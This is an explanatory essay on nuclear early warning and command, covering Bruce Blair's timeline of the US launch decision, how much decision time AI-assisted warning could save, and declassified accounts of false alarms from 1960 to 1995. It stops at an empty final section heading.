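# Automated early warning, decision time and false alarms in nuclear crises

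## From missile launch to launch order, step by step

A nuclear early warning system is the set of satellites, radars, computers and crews that a state uses to detect missile launches and judge whether they are an attack. The United States and Russia both run such systems around the clock. Each also keeps nuclear missiles ready to fire within minutes, so that its leader could in principle order their launch before an incoming attack landed. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications that carry the warning to the leader and the leader's order to the missile crews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American version consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

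A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. In that time, satellites have to detect the launch, crews have to assess it and officers have to reach the president. If the president orders retaliation, the order has to be sent and the missiles launched within the same half-hour. The decision time is the minutes left for the president to think. Warning crews have sometimes raised false alarms, so the president would spend part of that time judging whether the attack is real.

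The American procedure is the best documented. Official sources describe its equipment and lines of authority, but most of the published figures for how many minutes the steps take come from the analyst Bruce Blair. He served as a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, later worked on nuclear command at the Brookings Institution and Princeton University, and co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. Blair wanted the United States to give up the option of launching before an attack lands, and short time estimates supported his argument. He also knew the launch steps from experience. His figures are an informed outsider's reconstruction of a classified process.

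### Satellites, then radars

A ballistic missile's engines burn for the first four to seven minutes of flight, producing exhaust hot enough for infrared sensors in orbit to detect. According to Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), American satellites detect the plume about one minute after launch and immediately send the data to several command centres. The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, whose deployment began in 2011 to replace satellites of 1970s design. Some stay over one region in geosynchronous orbit, and others follow long elliptical orbits. When the engines stop, the plume disappears, and the warheads coasting through space are hard to detect with infrared sensors built to spot launches.

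Radars then take over. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it can follow a cold warhead in mid-flight. From the track, a computer can work out where the warhead will land. But a radar needs a line of sight, and a missile from the far side of the planet is below the horizon for its first minutes. In Blair's timeline, the ground radars detect the missiles between the tenth and the fifteenth minute. The unit that does this work has seven ground radars and three satellite constellations, according to a U.S. Air Force document. The radar sites include Alaska, Cape Cod, California, Greenland and northern England.

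The American procedure uses both infrared satellites and radar. A U.S. Senate report from the 96th Congress (1979–81) already described a two-step process that began with the satellites. Officials now call this two-sensor confirmation "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service explains as drawing on two independent sources of information that use different physical principles. The reasoning is that most things that cause a false alarm in one kind of sensor won't cause one in the other. For example, sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a missile plume in infrared, but it returns no radar echo.

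Satellite reports arrive in the first minute, but radar confirmation comes perhaps ten minutes later. Officers alert the president on the satellite evidence, so the president is already deliberating when the radar evidence arrives.

### The crew's assessment

The people who first look at the data work in a handful of centres. The main ones belong to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation, and to U.S. Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. A 2011 Strategic Command instruction, later released in redacted form, describes their work. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) goes through it point by point. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction.

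The instruction divides the job into three roles. Detection means picking out a real event, such as a missile launch, from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the event's location and heading whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means passing the result to the command centres by computer link or voice. Each role has what the instruction calls an anomalous report rate. Operators can adjust this rate, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". The right setting depends on the purpose. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders have chosen speed and accepted more false reports, because a soldier loses little by taking cover unnecessarily. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning to be both timely and unambiguous.

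The crews must give a preliminary assessment within three minutes of the first sensor reports, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit of "less than two minutes", but this comes from a fictional scene about a Space Force sergeant in 2028, based on open sources, so it deserves less weight. Either limit gives the crews time to check whether the sensors are working and the data are consistent, but hardly any time to investigate further.

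The crew then reports its level of confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile attack: none, medium or high. Blair noted that crews have to assess events every day, many of them civilian launches or missile tests, and that the growth of missile programmes in Asia over the preceding decade had made these events harder to interpret. He wrote that even the worst alarms of the Cold War did not reach the president, but that more recent presidents have been told of ambiguous launches while the missiles were still in flight.

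### Conference, choice and order

A report of medium or high confidence sets off an emergency conference by telephone or video. In Blair's timeline, this step lasts from the fourth minute to the ninth. Duty officers at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, or at Strategic Command notify the president and try to connect the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several senior commanders. Blair wrote that in exercises and real incidents, key advisers often failed to join in time, and that sometimes none did, which left the president alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command.

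An officer then gives a briefing of about one minute on the threat, the options for a response and their consequences, chiefly the number of civilians they would kill. In some high-threat situations the briefing may last only 30 seconds. Blair's accounts differ on who gives it. In October 2019 Blair assigned it to the commander of Strategic Command. Three months later, a revised timeline in *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) assigned it to the war room's deputy director for operations (a one-star officer) or a colonel standing in, but kept the same timings. The options come from war plans drawn up beforehand, and a summary of them travels with the president in a satchel known as the football.

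The president then deliberates from about the tenth minute to the seventeenth. Briefers interrupt with updates as radar data arrives, and the president may consult advisers but need not. Once the president names an option, officers in the war room ask for proof of identity. The president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit", and the exchange takes about half a minute. The biscuit only proves the president's identity. The military holds the codes that unlock the weapons and those that crews use to confirm an order is genuine.

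Between minutes 18 and 20, the war room writes the launch order and sends it directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews. The order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the chosen plan, the start time, the unlock codes and the authentication codes. The crews in the underground launch centres compare the codes with those in their safes, set the missiles to their wartime targets and send the launch signal by about minute 22. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes in a pre-programmed sequence. The first Russian warheads begin to explode between minutes 27 and 30.

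Only silo-based missiles can be launched before the incoming warheads land. A submarine must first rise to about 150 feet and spin up the gyroscopes that guide its missiles, so its first launch comes about 15 minutes after the order, by which time the attack has landed. Bombers based in the United States need eight hours or more to come within range.

### Who may order a launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council paper that reserved the decision for the president. The authority rests mostly on policy and tradition, and its usual legal basis is the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, neither Congress nor the military can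 overrule the order. The secretary of defense has no power to confirm or block it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers may question an order that looks illegal, but the Research Service expects this to lead to consultation and changes in the order more often than to refusal.

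According to Blair, Cold War presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave senior officers advance permission to launch if an attack had killed or cut off the civilian leadership, and President Clinton quietly withdrew that permission around 1993. Advance permission made it less urgent for the president to decide before the warheads arrived, but it could leave the decision to unelected officers.

Russia's launch process has the same steps. The Soviet Union acquired satellites good enough to support a launch on warning in the early 1980s, about a decade after the United States. The Russian president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a communications briefcase comparable to the American nuclear football, but public accounts differ on whether the president could order a launch alone. Unlike the United States, Russia keeps more of its deployed strategic warheads on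 land than at sea, although some of its land-based missiles are on mobile launchers, which are harder to find than silos. Russia also has a system of pre-arranged retaliation, Perimeter, in case it loses its leadership, with no acknowledged American counterpart.

### Launch on warning and riding out an attack

The steps so far assume that the president wants the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land. Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives. American officials generally call this "launch under attack". The alternative is riding out an attack, or waiting until warheads have exploded before deciding whether to retaliate, when the leader no longer has to ask whether the warning is true.

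Public American doctrine long described the second policy, in which the country would absorb a first strike and then hit back. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that "at the operational level it was never accepted" and that the military built procedures that pushed the president towards launching early. Blair calls this pressure "jamming". President Reagan complained that he would have six minutes to decide. In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning but to keep it available.

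The pressure to decide quickly comes largely from the silos. Their locations are fixed and known, and an accurate warhead can destroy the missile inside. A president who waits may therefore lose some or most of the roughly 400 missiles in silos, which is why strategists call them "use-or-lose" weapons. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, and their crews can wait weeks or months for instructions. If the submarines would survive anyway, there may be little reason to hurry to save the missiles in silos.

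Blair answered that the command network is more vulnerable than the weapons. He argued that a few dozen warheads aimed at command posts and communications could kill the president and the successors or cut them off, leaving nobody able to order the surviving submarines to launch their missiles. He disliked this reason for haste but took it seriously, and he proposed building a command system that could survive an attack and scrapping the silo-based missiles.

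Others doubt that the silos are in such danger. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. If so, the case for launching early depends almost entirely on the vulnerability of the command network, and better communications would weaken that case more than better missiles would.

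Launch on warning was already disputed in the 1970s, when the physicist and government adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence and Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the *Washington Post*, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Supporters argue that an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike. Critics answer that the same readiness makes it possible to start a nuclear war by mistake. The Research Service also records an intermediate view, that the prompt option is harmless because the president can always decline it and because no president would mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out Russian attack. This is plausible in calm times, when a warning shows only a few possible missiles. It is less so in a crisis in which leaders already expect an attack, which is when Blair feared they would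 believe an alarm.

### The budget in minutes

The chain can be written as a subtraction:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − convening − transmission and launch

In this timeline, the convening step includes the one-minute briefing, because the president cannot choose among options before hearing them. The transmission and launch step begins when the president names an option and ends when the last missile has left its silo.

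The official estimate from the Research Service puts flight time at around 30 minutes for long-range missiles from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles fired from submarines nearer to American shores. Blair puts the submarine figure at 10 to 15 minutes. The other figures come from his timeline. Detection takes one minute and assessment three. Convening and briefing take six, from the fourth minute to the tenth, and transmission and launch take ten, from the seventeenth minute to the twenty-seventh. Together, these steps take a fixed 20 minutes.

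| | Land-based missile, 30 min | Land-based missile, 27 min | Submarine missile, 15 min | Submarine missile, 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| Detection | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Assessment | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Convening and briefing | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Transmission and launch | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Decision time** | **10** | **7** | **−5** | **−10** |

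The president has seven to ten minutes to decide on a response to a land-based missile, depending on whether the deadline is the first warhead's arrival or a round half-hour. Most published estimates are in or near this range. Blair estimated about six minutes in 2020, and The Japan Times (2017) reported his upper limit as ten. The Research Service attributes "less than 10 minutes" to unnamed analysts, so that figure is no more official than Blair's. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on nuclear proliferation, estimates two to three minutes at best.

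Much of the uncertainty comes from the last term. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, allows only two minutes for launching land-based missiles, which leaves 28 for all the other steps. Falcone and colleagues use five minutes as the minimum. Blair wrote in 2018 that all 400 missiles could be gone less than five minutes after the president's order, half of what his later timeline implies. If launching takes five minutes instead of ten, the president has 15 of the 30 minutes. This disagreement about launch procedures, which has nothing to do with sensors or software, therefore changes the president's decision time by more than the length of the crew's entire assessment.

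A missile launched from a submarine at close range would land five minutes before the last American missile could leave, even if the president decided instantly. Shortening the launch term to five minutes closes that gap but still leaves no time to decide. The deadline is looser if the warhead is heading for Washington and the silos lie far inland. The order then only has to leave the Pentagon before the warhead arrives, which on Blair's timeline takes three minutes from the president's choice. A 15-minute flight would leave two minutes for the decision, but a 10-minute flight would still leave none. Blair likewise concluded that missiles from submarines off the coast would leave so little time as to "foreclose" launching on warning. Cruise missiles could be worse, because they fly low and might escape detection until the first explosion.

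### What faster software could return

Supporters of AI in missile warning often argue that it would give leaders more time. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior official for arms control on the National Security Council staff, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that faster detection and faster merging of intelligence might give a president a few more minutes to choose between attacking, riding out the attack or doing something else, and that "those few minutes matter a lot". They do matter, but speeding up those steps can save no more time than the steps now take.

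Software that speeds up a step can save no more time than the step takes. If crews assess a warning in about two minutes, a program that did it instantly would save two minutes, or three by Blair's figure. A perfect detector would save one more. Two extra minutes would be a useful gain when decision time is seven minutes, an increase of more than a quarter. In the submarine case, even saving all four minutes would leave decision time at minus one minute.

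Software also cannot shorten some of the delay. The flight time depends on the missile's trajectory, and radars cannot confirm an attack until the warheads come into view. If software finished the satellite assessment at once and officers woke the president three minutes sooner, the president would have three more minutes to think, but those minutes would come before there was any radar evidence.

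Assessment sometimes runs past its time limit, so automation could save more time than the limit suggests. Blair wrote that in two of the most serious Cold War false alarms, crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning, although they were allowed three. A system that settled such a case in one minute would save seven minutes. To do so, it would have to distinguish a false alarm from an attack when trained people with the same data are in doubt, which depends more on its accuracy than on its speed.

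Other steps could save more time. Reaching the president and the advisers takes twice as long as the assessment, and the launch step takes more than three times as long. A conference line that advisers could join at once, or a decision to let the last missiles leave later, would save minutes without having a machine judge a warning. Riding out an attack removes the deadline. At a roundtable of 30 specialists and officials that informed the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), participants similarly noted that decision time can come from several sources, some perhaps less risky than AI, and they knew of no official method for comparing them. The sum also treats flight time as fixed, although a rival that sees warning getting faster may change its forces in response.

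### Fixed rules, classifiers and language models

The word "AI" covers programs that would enter this chain at different points and go wrong in different ways. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes older, rule-based AI from machine learning, and describes generative AI, which produces new text or images, as the newest form of machine learning.

A rule-based program follows rules written by its programmers. In missile warning, a rule might flag a heat source as a launch if it exceeds a certain brightness, lasts longer than a certain time and moves in a certain way. Engineers can read and change the thresholds, and when the program errs, they can usually trace the error to a rule that did not cover the circumstances. Warning centres have used such programs for decades.

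A machine-learning classifier gets its rule from examples. Its developers give it many recordings labelled "launch" or "not a launch", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained program then gives each new recording a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold the developers chose. Such a program can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down. But no one has a recording of a large nuclear attack to train it on. Falcone and colleagues point out that developers would have to use simulations instead, which depend on intelligence about the adversary's missiles.

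A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, and with further training it answers questions and writes reports. It is poorly suited to interpreting a stream of infrared measurements and is more likely to be used later in the process, for written work such as summarising intelligence, comparing reports and drafting the briefing that a commander gives the president. Its typical error is a fluent statement that has no basis, which a reader with one minute to absorb a briefing is unlikely to catch.

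In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States already used rule-based programs in several parts of its nuclear forces, including to merge early warning data, and was probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the United States was considering generative AI.

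## How false alarms arise

A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. Some begin when a satellite or radar detects a harmless object, such as the moon or a research rocket. Others begin in the computers and communication lines that handle the sensor data, when a part fails or practice data gets into the live system. Officers can identify a computer error by checking the sensors directly, but when the radar itself reports a missile, they need a second sensor or more time.

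The most complete records cover a series of false alarms in the United States in 1979 and 1980, which the Pentagon, the Senate and Congress's auditors investigated.

### Three levels of conference

Four American command posts judged warnings together at that time: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's war room and its alternate in Maryland. When data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which also describes the two-step check by satellite and radar, sets out three levels of conference and counts how often officers had used each.

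| Conference | Who takes part | What it is for | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Deciding whether the data show a threat | 1,622 | 2,228 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the threat and taking first steps to protect forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Responding to a threat that persists | 0 | 0 |

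Officers held about four display conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Most were routine, held because a satellite had picked up heat from something other than a missile launch or because technicians had moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Only 78 of the conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 concerned a possible threat to North America. The senators gave no reason for the increase in routine conferences, but they attributed the large number to the satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch and so also picked up many things that were not launches.

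An older official count is far lower. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms between 1960 and December 1976, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. This cannot be a count of the same thing as the thousands of conferences in 18 months. It presumably leaves out everything that duty officers dismissed among themselves.

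### The moon and other harmless objects

On 5 October 1960 an early warning radar at Thule, in north-western Greenland, reported dozens of Soviet missiles heading for North America. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway.

A radar echo from a missile 4,800 kilometres away returns in about three hundredths of a second, while an echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds. A radar that sends a pulse every few hundredths of a second sends dozens more before the moon's echo returns. If its program matches each echo to the latest pulse, it calculates too short a delay, and the moon appears as close as a missile.

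In the usual account of that day, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, which made a Soviet attack on North America hard to believe. Officers soon decided the report was false, and engineers later changed the program to reject echoes from the moon.

The level the alarm reached is less clear. Gulf News, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. If the moon alarm was one of the seven Brzezinski counted, NORAD's commander had no confidence in it. Both accounts could be true if the radar's computer produced the highest warning automatically and the commander then rejected it.

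Radars continued to mistake harmless objects for missiles. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's war room telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, and added him to a threat assessment conference. Odom (1979) recounts in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars was reporting "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He had four or five minutes left and wondered how to use them. The duty officer considered escalating to a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

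Hart and Goldwater reported that the object was a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Another radar had produced a similar error a few weeks earlier, also with "high confidence". Both radars had accurately tracked real objects, so checking whether they were working would not have exposed the errors. Odom wrote that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

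Even a correctly identified missile can raise a false alarm. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Computers draw a "fan" on the map to show where a missile might land. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference and had to infer the purpose of the launch from the first minutes of flight.

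### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. The crew of the Russian early warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, saw an object whose speed and steep path resembled those of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. The stages it dropped could look like separating warheads.

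Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew, who reported a possible missile. The crew and their superiors tracked it and, according to most accounts, concluded within about eight minutes that it would not land in Russia. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch.

In the alarming version of the story, the warning activated the Russian leaders' communications briefcases, and President Boris Yeltsin had only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The main evidence is Yeltsin's statement the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some accounts add that Russian submarines went on higher alert.

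Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Russia came close to deciding to launch, and there are good reasons to agree. Yeltsin was in political trouble over the war in Chechnya and had a motive to appear vigilant. A single rocket also looks very little like an American first strike, which would involve hundreds of warheads. Those who take the incident more seriously answer that a single missile could still have been dangerous, because one warhead exploding at high altitude might have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack.

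If Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active, that would show that the warning had reached him, but not that anyone had recommended a launch or that he had considered one. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the alarm reached a high level in the Russian system and that officers resolved it by watching the rocket's track. Officials then changed how they passed on notices of research launches, because the information that would have prevented the alarm had already been in Moscow.

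### Test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed about 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. No sensor had detected any missiles. Computer staff at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, were testing software with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically sent it to other command centres.

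An attack written for a test is meant to be realistic, and nothing on the display showed that this one was simulated. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, pointed out that it had the expected pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

The false alarm of November 9, 1979 was exposed because some sensor data also reached SAC and the Pentagon's war room directly, without passing through NORAD. A memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter describes the checks (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the war room noticed that the direct reports contradicted NORAD's. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200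 on their way. Meanwhile, the war room had called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data lasted three minutes and that NORAD delivered its verdict after eight.

Before the matter was settled, NORAD launched ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane left Andrews Air Force Base without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. But Brown told Carter in his memorandum that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no American nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his memorandum was top secret, and in it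 he admitted that the launch of the fighters and the command plane needed correction.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD investigated for four months but could not establish what had happened. Its commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that nobody could reproduce the exact fault in the machine that recorded and generated the messages, and he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both (Hartinger 1980). According to the National Security Archive, NORAD staff had previously asked for a separate computer for testing but were refused for lack of money.

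After the alarm, Brown banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The Air Force then built the separate test centre. Hart and Goldwater noted that approval would normally have taken 12 to 18 months. Officials approved the centre in less than two months, and it began work in September 1980.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was inaccurate and that their forces were under reliable control. But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote in a memorandum that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. The National Security Archive later published the memorandum.

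### A chip that turned zeros into twos

The next alarms came from a fault in the line between NORAD and the other command posts. NORAD's computer continuously sent messages over this line to check that it was open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of those zeros with twos.

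The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and then cleared. The only response was a technical investigation. The second incident began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June and lasted half an hour. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Brown to Carter, SAC's screen first showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon 200. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. In less than two minutes, the SAC controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines.

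SAC's screen cleared and the crews shut down their engines. Six minutes after the first false display, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, a display in the Pentagon's war room falsely showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The war room's duty officer called a missile display conference and then upgraded it to a threat assessment conference. NORAD assessed that there was no attack, because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first display, and SAC ended its alert one minute later.

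Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had suspected an error within minutes. The officers saw that the sensors were detecting no missiles, that different posts were receiving different numbers, and that the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. NORAD's screens never showed the false missiles, because they received their data by another route. This helped officers to reject the warning, but it also meant that NORAD did not know what its computer was sending to everyone else.

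The forces kept responding after the officers had stopped believing the warning. The duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also starts some protective measures, so the Pacific commander's emergency command plane prepared to leave. It took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. The president's emergency plane taxied to its take-off position but stayed on the ground, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

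NORAD changed its program to catch the error if it came back. Its engineers also ran the computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. They did so on the afternoon of 6 June, but the new check did not stop the false data. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and crews started their engines again. NORAD's commander immediately expressed no confidence in the warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers did not convene a threat assessment conference this time and that the president's plane did not move. SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes.

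NORAD switched to a backup computer that used different hardware and software, and the command posts opened a permanent voice line. Later changes removed the space for the number of missiles from the line-check message. New programs checked whether each outgoing message matched its source data, and NORAD's officers got a screen showing what they were sending. SAC's duty officers had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack, but now they had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first, except in special circumstances.

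In 1981 *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that these changes should prevent similar alarms. GAO also wanted NORAD to be exempt from using a standard military computer system that did not meet its needs. Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the warning system still relied on incompatible computers. Engineers were also not entirely certain about the chip. Brown told Carter in July 1980 that they had been unable to make it fail again.

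### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms is one that Brzezinski told Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary. Gates retold it in his memoir *From the Shadows*. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and said the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so he asked Odom to confirm the launch and make sure SAC was getting its planes into the air. Odom called back with a figure of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

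Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which suggests it happened on 9 November 1979. The National Security Archive used that date in 2012, but Kimball dated the call to 3 June 1980.

The documents fit June better than November. The alarm of 3 June ran from 2:26 a.m. to about 3 a.m., while Brown's account of November leaves less than six minutes for three calls. A display of zeros would show 2,200 if two of the zeros turned into twos, and that number does not match the 1,400 missiles of November. Bomber crews started their engines in June but not in November. Odom also followed the June conference as it happened and afterwards called it "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. Gates, or Brzezinski himself, may have wrongly attributed the June alarm to the better-known cause of the November one.

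The June date does not settle whether Brzezinski received a call, which neither Brown's memorandum nor the White House fact sheet mentions. That part of the story depends on one man's memory of another's recollection. If it is accurate, Brzezinski was within a minute of telephoning the president about an attack warning that officers at the command posts already thought was false.

### Whether more safeguards make warning safer

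The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to argue that adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. He built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called some accidents "normal" because the design of a system makes them likely sooner or later. Perrow was describing systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and in which one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene.

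The usual answer to unreliable parts is redundancy, meaning spare parts and duplicate checks. If two independent checks each fail once in 100 times, both will fail together only once in 10,000 times. Sagan objected that the checks are often not independent. A single fault can make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure, and this removes most of the calculated benefit. Each extra safeguard also makes the system harder to understand, and people who trust the backup may take greater risks.

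Sagan's main example involved the Thule radar that had detected the moon. In the 1960s SAC kept a bomber flying near the station so that, if the radar's signal stopped, the crew could see whether the station had been attacked or had merely lost its connection. On 21 January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. He asked what would have happened if the plane had hit the station and one of the bombs had exploded fully. Officers in the United States would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, while other sensors detected a nuclear explosion. The crash would have caused a false alarm by producing the same evidence as an attack, although the bomber was there to help prevent false alarms.

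Declassified records from 1979 and 1980 contain smaller examples of precautions that caused or escalated false alarms. NORAD sent continuous messages to show that its communication line worked, and a faulty chip turned them into attack warnings. Engineers ran a simulated attack to make the computers more reliable, and it appeared on live warning screens. A conference called to end an alarm led to a command plane taking off.

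Defenders of the system reply that people caught every one of these alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. SAC had only protected its bombers from being caught on the ground, and sending them to attack would have required many more decisions by senior people. An opinion article on the defence website Warrior Maven also calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, noting that officers never convened a missile attack conference. Redundancy also helped expose the false missiles of November 1979, because SAC and the Pentagon had their own connections to the sensors.

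The record of caught false alarms is strong evidence against the claim that the world was minutes from war in 1979 or 1980, but weaker evidence that the system will catch future ones. Suppose the seven alarms up to 1976 and the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 were eleven independent tests, all of which the system passed. A system that failed 24 per cent of such tests would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all eleven. The true failure rate is probably much lower, because an alarm has to get past several groups of people before it can lead to a launch. But that estimate is based on the system's design, and the record is too short to prove it.

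The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also happened under favourable conditions, since the United States and the Soviet Union were on bad terms but not in an acute military confrontation. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that officers might have gone further in their response if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Most of the serious errors in those two years also either arose downstream of the sensors or involved a single missile, so officers could rule out an attack by checking that the sensors showed no launch or by waiting a few minutes. A fault that produced a plausible mass attack in both the satellite and the radar data would be much harder to catch.

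Sagan also complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator and ignored how they had organised the system. The record partly supports him. On 7 June 1980 Brown told Carter privately that the alarms had weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". Six days later, Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) proposed telling the public that human safeguards would catch all false alarms. The senators did look at the organisation. They found responsibility for missile warning divided among four Air Force commands and called this disturbing, but saw no evidence that it had contributed to the June incidents.

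Officers had quickly recognised the data as false, but confusion followed while they searched for its source. The senators also asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack during that search. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one.

Odom thought the armed services should not investigate the problem alone, and in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission. He also wanted a command system that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

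## How much an alarm should be believed

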